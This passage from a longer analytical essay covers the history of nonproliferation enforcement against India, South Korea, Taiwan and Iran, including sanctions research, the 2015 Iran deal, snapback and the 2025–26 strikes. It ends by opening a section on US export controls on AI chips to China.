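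India avoided the treaty's obligations by staying out of it, but it had made promises to its suppliers. Canada had given it a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in July 1960, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*. The United States supplied the heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Abraham and Ramana note that both countries supplied India on the condition that it use the reactor's products only for peaceful purposes.

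On 18 May 1974 India set off an underground explosion using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India put the yield at 12 kilotons, though Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* gives about 8 as more likely. India described the test as research into mining and oil recovery, so it could claim to have kept its word on peaceful use. Few suppliers accepted this, because a "peaceful" nuclear explosive works the same way as a bomb. India had breached the rule openly while disputing what it meant.

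### What the embargo slowed

Canada cut off almost all nuclear assistance to India. But the United States kept sending fuel to two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, until a 1978 law made exports conditional on inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s.

The test also led the exporters to organise. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on nuclear export guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them through its own export controls. The group has no treaty or inspectors. At first the guidelines called for restraint in selling the most sensitive equipment and for inspection of what the members sold. Canada had wanted inspectors to have access to every nuclear facility in the buying country,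 but France resisted, and the group adopted that condition only in 1992.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that Indian officials had not prepared the civil nuclear programme for an embargo, and that losing heavy water and help in producing it did the most damage because India's reactor designs depended on it. Canadian engineers had been helping to build a second power reactor in Rajasthan. India had to finish it alone, and it entered commercial service in 1981, thirteen years after construction began. In the 1980s the government planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but by then India had about 2,700. The embargo explains only part of the shortfall, because the programme was already struggling before 1974.

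India responded by making what it could no longer buy. It developed its own versions of the Canadian reactor design and learned to produce heavy water so well that it later exported some, including to South Korea. According to The Tribune's *1974 curbs pushed India to nuclear self-reliance*, Rajagopala Chidambaram, a physicist who worked on the 1974 and 1998 tests, wrote in a memoir that suppliers would have imposed the restrictions anyway. Chidambaram had good reason to present the embargo as a stimulus to Indian science. But India's atomic energy department had aimed for self-reliance since its founding, so the embargo probably sped up an existing policy.

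The embargo hurt India's weapons programme less than its power stations. Before any supplier group existed, India had a reactor that produced plutonium and a plant that could extract it. In 1985 it started up a larger research reactor of its own design, which outside inspectors could not visit. Diplomacy had more effect on testing than the embargo did. According to Atomic Archive, the United States persuaded India not to follow the 1974 explosion with others at the time. In December 1995, after American satellites had detected preparations at the test site, the Indian government again held back from testing. India went 24 years without a second test but improved its weapon designs during that time.

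### The tests of 1998 and the return to nuclear trade

India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. The Glenn Amendment requires the United States to cut off a wide range of aid and trade to a state that acquires nuclear weapons outside the group recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that a president cannot simply decline to apply such laws. President Bill Clinton ended military sales, government credits and most aid. The United States and its allies also held up World Bank loans, and Japan, India's largest donor, froze new aid.

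The sanctions soon weakened. France and Russia refused to join, and in June Russia signed an agreement to build two large reactors in India. The Indian government raised $4.2 billion that summer by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Pakistan had also tested weapons in May and faced the same penalties. American farmers could have lost wheat sales there, so Congress exempted food exports within two months. It then gave Clinton the power to waive other measures. President George W. Bush lifted nearly all the rest on 22 September 2001, when he wanted help from both countries after the attacks of 11 September. India had promised not to test again but had not given up any weapons.

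The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded in response to India's first test, made an exception for India in September 2008. The United States lobbied hard for this waiver, which let members sell India reactors and fuel even though India remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India repeated its promise not to test, separated its civil reactors from its military ones and opened to inspection 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building.

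India needed the deal because a uranium shortage had left its power reactors running at roughly half capacity. More than thirty years after India's first test, the denial of supplies could still pressure it into accepting inspections of its civil reactors, but never came close to making it disarm.

### South Korea's secret programme

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961 until his assassination in 1979, began to doubt American protection in 1970, when President Richard Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. By late 1974, American intelligence had learned that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted atomic bombs by 1977, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017). The fall of South Vietnam in 1975 added to Park's doubts about American protection.

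South Korea's nuclear weapons programme was code-named Project 890. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes it using a declassified CIA study from 1978. About fifty scientists and technicians worked on a warhead and made little progress, while a missile team grew to more than 250. Nobody in the government had written a study of whether South Korea should have nuclear weapons.

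South Korea also lacked plutonium. On 12 April 1975 it signed a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that same spring because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a power reactor. The treaty allows reprocessing under inspection, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the French deal in September, so the United States was demanding more than the treaty required. Korean officials asked why they could not have a small reprocessing plant when Japan, which had not yet ratified the treaty, was buying a much larger one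 from France. One State Department bureau privately questioned how far the United States could legitimately press a treaty member over such a plant.

### How South Korea gave way

American diplomats first asked South Korea to cancel the contract in August 1975, and its government refused twice over the next two months. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) judged that the Koreans were partly bluffing and that they expected the United States to back down. Habib and Lord recommended warning South Korea that if it went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor. South Korea was counting on many more such loans. By 1982 the US Export-Import Bank had lent $2.5 billion for South Korea's Westinghouse reactors, according to the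 Multinational Monitor (1982).

Habib and Lord also recognised that American pressure would weaken if South Korea could buy reactors elsewhere, and French companies were already discussing sales. The United States therefore needed the other suppliers to cooperate. Canada was willing to do so because it had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's test, and it delayed its own reactor agreement with South Korea.

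France was harder to persuade. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) shows that its atomic energy commission wanted the sale, while President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American missile technology and a powerful American computer. Giscard did not want to break a French contract himself, so he asked the Americans to get South Korea to cancel it and withheld approval for the plant in the meantime. Money was a small obstacle. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a White House staff memorandum by Lodal and Elliott, reported that France would accept cancellation if someone reimbursed the company for the roughly $4 million it had spent.

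Historians disagree about how openly the United States threatened the alliance. According to Hayes and Moon, American officials told Park's government that the programme endangered it. The plan that Habib and Lord favoured ruled out threats to the security relationship. But Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had already warned Park in August 1975 that a weapons programme could undermine political relations between the two countries, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Limited Retrenchment in East Asia*. In a December cable, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), Kissinger told his ambassador to ask whether South Korea would risk the two countries' shared interests for the plant. He also offered help with making reactor fuel if Park cancelled it. The record suggests a strong hint more than an ultimatum, although some papers from those weeks remain secret.

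South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Choi and Lee think Park's government resisted partly to bargain, holding out for compensation until it saw that France would not deliver. If so, it gained little, because two rounds of talks on further American nuclear help produced no new agreement.

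Park suspended all of Project 890 in December 1976, partly because of American pressure. The CIA also cited the project's poor results and the lack of any urgent need for a bomb. The United States had probably reassured Park of its resolve that August, when it sent warships and flew daily bomber missions near North Korea after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border.

Outside pressure also divided Park's government. The CIA reported that the economic planners, the electricity company and the foreign ministry turned against the programme in late 1975 because it endangered the alliance with the United States. These institutions stood to lose the most if the alliance broke down. Hayes and Moon caution that historians still dispute who opposed whom inside Park's office.

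South Korea had given up the plant but was still interested in weapons. Lodal and Elliott had warned in 1975 that its reasons for wanting a bomb would remain. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons and ground troops from the country. Park's missile engineers resumed work that September, although in June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of renewed work on warhead design. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power in 1980, scrapped what was left because he needed President Ronald Reagan's support for his new regime.

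### Taiwan's two retreats

Taiwan began its own programme after China's 1964 test and bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as CIRUS. In 1976 international inspections and American intelligence raised suspicions that it was preparing to extract plutonium. Under American pressure, its leaders promised not to. The following year they shut down the reactor temporarily and dismantled a reprocessing laboratory.

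A decade later Taiwan was secretly building new equipment to separate plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, had been reporting to the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then insisted that Taiwan close the reactor for good, and it did.

By 1988 the United States no longer recognised Taiwan's government and had ended their defence treaty, so it could not threaten to withdraw a formal guarantee. But it still supplied most of Taiwan's advanced weapons and the fuel for its nuclear power stations. Taiwan's first retreat had not been permanent, and the United States stopped the second attempt partly because it had an informant inside the programme.

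### Why India held out

South Korea depended on the United States far more than India did. In 1973 it hosted 42,000 American military personnel, and its economy was growing through exports, which made up about a quarter of its output in the mid-1970s, compared with about a twentieth of India's. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes because their leaders relied so heavily on markets that the United States dominated. In the inequality, their cost of exclusion (X) was very high. India had built a more closed economy for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons, and this limited the harm others could do to it.

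The American guarantee gave South Korea something else to lose and reduced its need for a bomb. India had no comparable protection from any nuclear power. Suppose, for illustration, that American protection is worth 100 to South Korea, and that a bomb would be worth 60 to it without that protection. If the United States is certain to discover a bomb programme and withdraw its protection, building a bomb would leave South Korea 40 worse off. But if South Korea's leaders come to think the Americans may withdraw anyway, and so value the protection at only 50, trading it for a bomb looks like a gain of 10.

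A threat to withdraw protection therefore works only if the other state trusts that protection and is promised that it will continue in return for compliance. When Schlesinger warned Park in 1975, he also privately assured him that he foresaw no basic change in troop numbers for five years. Carter's withdrawal plan undermined that assurance, and South Korea resumed missile work. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* reaches a similar conclusion from American efforts in several countries. Governments were most likely to give up making nuclear fuel if they considered their relationship with the United States vital and believed that the fuel programme would endanger it.

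Timing helped India as well. India already had plutonium when the suppliers began to coordinate, while South Korea was still trying to buy a plant to produce it. India's nuclear test had alarmed the exporters, which made it harder for later buyers to follow the same route. An embargo can stop a programme if the state still lacks something it needs and cannot make. American controls on AI chips rest on the same reasoning. Once the state has what it lacked, an embargo mostly makes expansion more expensive.

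The United States would probably find South Korea harder to stop today, because other countries now sell reactors, fuel and loans, and South Korea exports reactors itself. The American threat to the financing of the Kori-2 reactor was powerful because South Korea had few alternatives, and diplomats spent months making sure that France did not offer one.

How long other countries keep punishing a state depends partly on how much they need it. The United States lifted its sanctions on India when it wanted help against terrorism, and it sought the 2008 waiver when it saw India as a large market and a counterweight to China. Pakistan benefited even sooner. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, but restored it on a large scale after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan an essential partner, and Pakistan went on to build a bomb.

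South Korea had counted on similar treatment. Hayes and Moon report that Park's staff pointed to Israel, which still received American military aid despite suspicions about its weapons, and concluded that the United States would eventually tolerate a Korean bomb. They misjudged their position, because although the United States valued South Korea, American officials feared that a Korean bomb would lead Japan to build one and draw China and the Soviet Union closer together. A protector has reason to forgive a valuable ally for building a bomb, but it also has reason to work hard to prevent it.

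### How often sanctions work

The most widely cited count of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues. They rated each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two ratings multiplied to 9 or more. In their 2007 edition, 70 of 204 episodes met that threshold, or 34 per cent. Sanctions aimed at a modest change of policy succeeded about half the time, and those aimed at a major one about 30 per cent of the time. This fits the inequality, because a target gives up more when it makes a major change.

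In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five, or about 4 per cent of all the cases, including South Korea's decision to give up the French plant. He found that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others and that the target had not made the concession in eight. Six more were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear.

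The two counts differ mainly because Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve a major aim without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues gave sanctions credit when they helped. The second, broader standard is more useful to a state deciding whether to defy a rule, since its opponents may combine several kinds of pressure.

Selection bias is a more serious limitation of both counts, and it also affects Khodjaev's list of precedents. The counts rely mostly on sanctions that governments imposed, along with some recorded threats, so they miss most of the programmes that a threat prevented. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and the threat of sanctions dissuades 70. The other 30 go ahead and face sanctions, and three stop. The recorded success rate is 3 out of 30, or 10 per cent, although the policy worked in 73 cases out of 100.

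Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, examined whether the threat of sanctions deters states from starting nuclear programmes. He analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He divided the period at the late 1970s because Congress had by then passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller found that sanctions imposed since then had failed to halt programmes already under way, but that states dependent on the United States for trade or security had become less likely to start one.

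The number of new programmes fell accordingly. Nearly a dozen countries began to pursue a bomb between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have in the decades since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014), adds that a credible threat can also stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan is one of his examples.

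The fall in new programmes may also have other causes, since in the same years more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers tightened their controls. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent states helps to rule out these causes, because the treaty and the controls applied to both groups. The comparison is less useful for ruling out the effect of American protection. States that rely on the United States for security have more to lose from American sanctions, but they also have less need for their own bomb, and the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers in a 2019 ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book nevertheless found his case for sanctions convincing.

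Miller's findings make India a less representative case than it looks. India started its programme before the threat of American sanctions was credible and depended little on the United States, so Miller would expect it to resist. Several states with closer American ties gave way. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that scholars believe the United States coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes.

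For the threat of sanctions to work, a state must also expect better treatment if it complies. The research institute CNAS (2019) warns that the United States has weakened this expectation by punishing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes.

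## Iran: inspections, restored sanctions and air strikes

Other states have tried nearly every form of external enforcement on Iran: inspections, UN sanctions, exclusion from banks and oil markets and, since June 2025, air strikes. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check what it declares.

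In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power stations mostly use fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs use about 90 per cent. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments believe that it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

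The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions that grew heavier until 2010. Iran openly refused, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In 2012 the United States and the European Union went well beyond the UN measures. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on relief from sanctions, and serious negotiations began.

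### What the 2015 deal required

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process (about 203 kilograms of uranium). For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old design and located at Natanz. It also agreed to remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium.

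The 3.67 per cent limit was important because most of the work of enrichment comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 993 are uranium-238. If the process loses no uranium-235, reaching 3.67 per cent means removing about 809 of those 993 atoms. Fewer than 5 remain at 60 per cent, and fewer than 1 at 90 per cent. A state holding uranium at 60 per cent has therefore done nearly all the work of making bomb material. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

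The deal gave inspectors far more access than the safeguards agreement had. They could monitor the enrichment plants continuously. They could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, for twenty years, and uranium mines and mills, for twenty-five. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared. If Iran objected to a visit, a commission of the deal's eight participants could order it to give access with five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. The whole process could take no more than 24 days.

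In return, the other participants lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran also kept the right to enrich, which the Security Council had denied it since 2006. Years of pressure had produced limits and inspections, but the states applying it had given up on ending enrichment.

### How snapback turned the veto around

Once the Security Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to bring them back. The negotiators solved this with a procedure called snapback, which the Council wrote into Resolution 2231 when it endorsed the deal. It had five steps:

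1. A participant that believed another was breaking the deal took its complaint to the joint commission, which had about five weeks to settle it unless the participants agreed to more.
2. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". This started a 30-day clock.
3. A Council member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
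4. The Council voted on the resolution before the 30 days ran out.
5. If the Council adopted it, the sanctions stayed off. Otherwise, all the old sanctions resolutions came back into force at the end of the thirtieth day.

A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A veto normally protects the accused state, because the Council is voting on whether to punish it. Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a single American, British or French veto was enough to restore them, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

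In the inequality, snapback raised the chance that the Council would punish a violation it knew about. Enforcement had failed at that step in the American steel cases. Snapback could not affect how faithfully governments would apply the sanctions.

### The United States leaves

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The deal was a political commitment rather than a ratified treaty, so he did not need a withdrawal clause.

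The United States then restored its own sanctions, including those on foreign companies that did business with Iran. The European governments opposed this and set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. European firms preferred to keep their American customers, and Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million.

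The United States faced almost no penalty for leaving the deal, while Iran, which had kept to it, was penalised as if it had broken it. A penalty cannot deter a state from breaking a deal if it applies whether or not the state complies. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose the cost of compliance (C) is 30 and Iran will lose 100 to sanctions in any case. Iran then loses 130 if it complies and 100 if it does not.

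Iran nevertheless waited a year, hoping the Europeans would find a way to compensate it. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, under a law that parliament had passed after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist. It began enriching to 60 per cent that April, days after sabotage at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks.

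Inspectors lost access as the programme grew. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule requiring early notice of new facilities in February 2021, and inspectors have not been inside its centrifuge workshops since. By November 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker judged in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran moving equipment or material to secret sites. Talks with President Joe Biden's administration on restoring the deal failed in 2022.

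The United States also lost the ability to use snapback. When it tried to start the procedure in August 2020, it argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members replied that a state that had left the deal could not use snapback, and the attempt failed.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June.

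The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran justified the law by citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

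Britain, France and Germany started snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could resume, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes in the Council, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

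Iran, Russia and China said the restoration of sanctions was void. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and failed to deliver the economic benefits they had promised. Britain, France and Germany replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had been breaking the deal's limits for six years.

Six UN Security Council resolutions again require Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) calls on every UN member to apply their financial and nuclear restrictions. But the UN relies on governments to carry out its sanctions, and two of Iran's most important partners do not accept that these sanctions are in force. China was already buying most of Iran's oil despite American sanctions. Snapback therefore restored the resolutions as intended, but made much less difference to what Iran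 lost by exclusion (X).

### The war of 2026

Iran let inspectors back into many of the facilities that the June attacks had not damaged, but kept them out of the bombed ones. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's board demanded that Iran provide precise information about its uranium. Iran replied the same day that the Cairo agreement was over.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck command posts, air defences, missile sites and some nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran. It later used satellite pictures to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant.

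In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They disagreed at once about what it meant. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of this interim deal, but Iran insisted they could come only after a final one, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran* (2026).

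On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, but no state has a veto on the board. Both have a veto in the Council, and snapback could be used only once, so ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) judged new sanctions unlikely. That week American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic.

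### What inspectors could verify in November 2026

In the quarter covered by the IAEA's report of 13 November, inspectors visited only one site in Iran, the Bushehr nuclear power station, from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent and matters little to the dispute.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium was 9,874.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. That was nearly 49 times the limit in the 2015 deal, though most of it was enriched to 5 per cent or less. Other governments worry about the 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. This stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so Iran had enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

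Nobody outside Iran had checked that stock for seventeen months, though IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks. The closed sites included the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the plants at Isfahan that convert uranium into other forms. The agency did not know where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any uranium, though diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel complex there. The agency also could not count Iran's centrifuges or tell whether enrichment had stopped. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

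The position had not improved by December. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and the Supreme Leader had not authorised talks. Eslami also said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild the damaged installations.

### Is inspection impossible under attack?

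Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and contrary to its essential security. In November it added that it could not even discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. In PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the lack of inspections reverses cause and effect.

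The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied most fully in a joint statement in September (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but pointed out that the IAEA no longer saw any technical or safety reason to stay away and was ready to return at short notice. They also said Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

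The Western governments have the stronger argument about physical danger. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and one damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, but inspectors still worked there in early June with Iran's help. Iran's breaches also began before the bombing. It stopped applying the rule on new facilities in 2021, and the board found against it a day before the first Israeli strike.

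But Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies find targets, and the joint statement does not address this. An inspector who located the surviving uranium would have to report it to an agency whose members include the United States and Israel. Iran would have reason to worry if it thought that a leak was possible, even an unintended one, and that another attack was likely. One of the four governments demanding access had bombed Iran twice in nine months, and Grossi himself told the agency's board in June that attacking any nuclear facility was "taboo" (IAEA, 2026).

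Iran pleads essential security as if the safeguards agreement had a security exception, but the IAEA does not accept that it has one. So Iran is in open breach while it remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by remaining it can still threaten to withdraw. It says it will let inspections resume when conditions allow. A firm American and Israeli promise to stop attacking would test whether it means this.

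### Did force set the programme back?

The June 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Satellite pictures showed that the attacks had also wrecked the plants that prepare natural uranium for enrichment (Rauf, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, 2025). Iranian officials have said that enrichment has stopped, which UN resolutions and sanctions had not achieved between 2006 and 2015.

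Rauf also called the strikes a major blow to international verification. In early 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency had also seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it. A state that starts with uranium at 60 per cent needs only a small plant to enrich it to weapons grade. Iran might build one inside Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names the complex as a possible place to restart the centrifuge programme.

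What other states need is enough warning to respond, and a slower programme does not always give them more of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs two months to make material for a bomb and that inspectors would notice after two weeks. Other governments have about six weeks to act. Bombing then raises the time needed to a year, but the inspectors have gone and nobody notices anything for eleven and a half months. The programme is six times slower, yet the warning has shrunk to two weeks. (The same problem would face proposals to attack AI facilities.)

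For Iran, force compares less badly than this example suggests. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iran could probably make enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week. Inspectors could therefore no longer have given much warning of that step, though building a weapon would have taken longer. Satellites and spies still provide some information, and Israel and the United States evidently had good intelligence on Iran, since they found and killed its leader. But intelligence agencies report to their own governments, while the IAEA's findings are open to Russia, China and every other member. Without inspectors, a government that suspects Iran will find it much harder to prove its suspicions to the states whose cooperation it needs.

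The 2015 deal had also limited the programme, and inspectors could see that Iran was keeping to the limits. The ten-year limit on centrifuges was due to start easing in January 2026. But if all its members had kept to the deal, Iran would still have been barred until 2031 from holding more than 203 kilograms of enriched uranium or enriching it above 3.67 per cent.

Iran is only partial evidence for Khodjaev's thesis. It kept enriching through sanctions, assassinations and sabotage, as he would expect of a state that puts strategic autonomy first. Yet it accepted deep limits in 2015 when other states offered sanctions relief, and nobody has shown that it has built a bomb. South Korea gave up its French plant because it hoped to keep American protection, but Iran now has little reason to expect that concessions would protect it. The United States left a deal that Iran was keeping, and later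 attacked Iran two days after a round of talks.

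## China and the American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, legal restrictions on supplying foreign users, to keep China from getting the best chips for training and running frontier models. The controls are one rival's policy towards another rather than a safety regime that both have agreed to, and no treaty or international body supports them. They are still the largest test so far of whether outsiders can restrain a state's AI.

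The official reasons for the controls are mostly military. In the Federal Register, the US Commerce Department listed electronic warfare, signals intelligence and mass surveillance among the uses of AI that concerned it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the real contest is over the compute needed to build advanced AI, and that the chips matter only as a means to it.

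The controls do not fit the inequality well. American diplomats told South Korea which plant to give up and what it would lose if it refused, but the United States has not named anything China could do about its AI to get the chips back. Like Iran after 2018, China bears the cost of exclusion (X) whether or not it holds back, so the controls cannot deter it from building frontier models. At most, they make the work slower and more expensive.

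### Where the chip supply chain narrows

An AI chip does its calculations on a logic die, a small piece of silicon. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die store data and supply it fast enough to keep the die working. According to the research group Epoch AI, a single logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now join several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large dies with eight stacks of memory.

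Very few companies can carry out any one step. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but manufactures none of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the dies and assembles most of the packages. To print its finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

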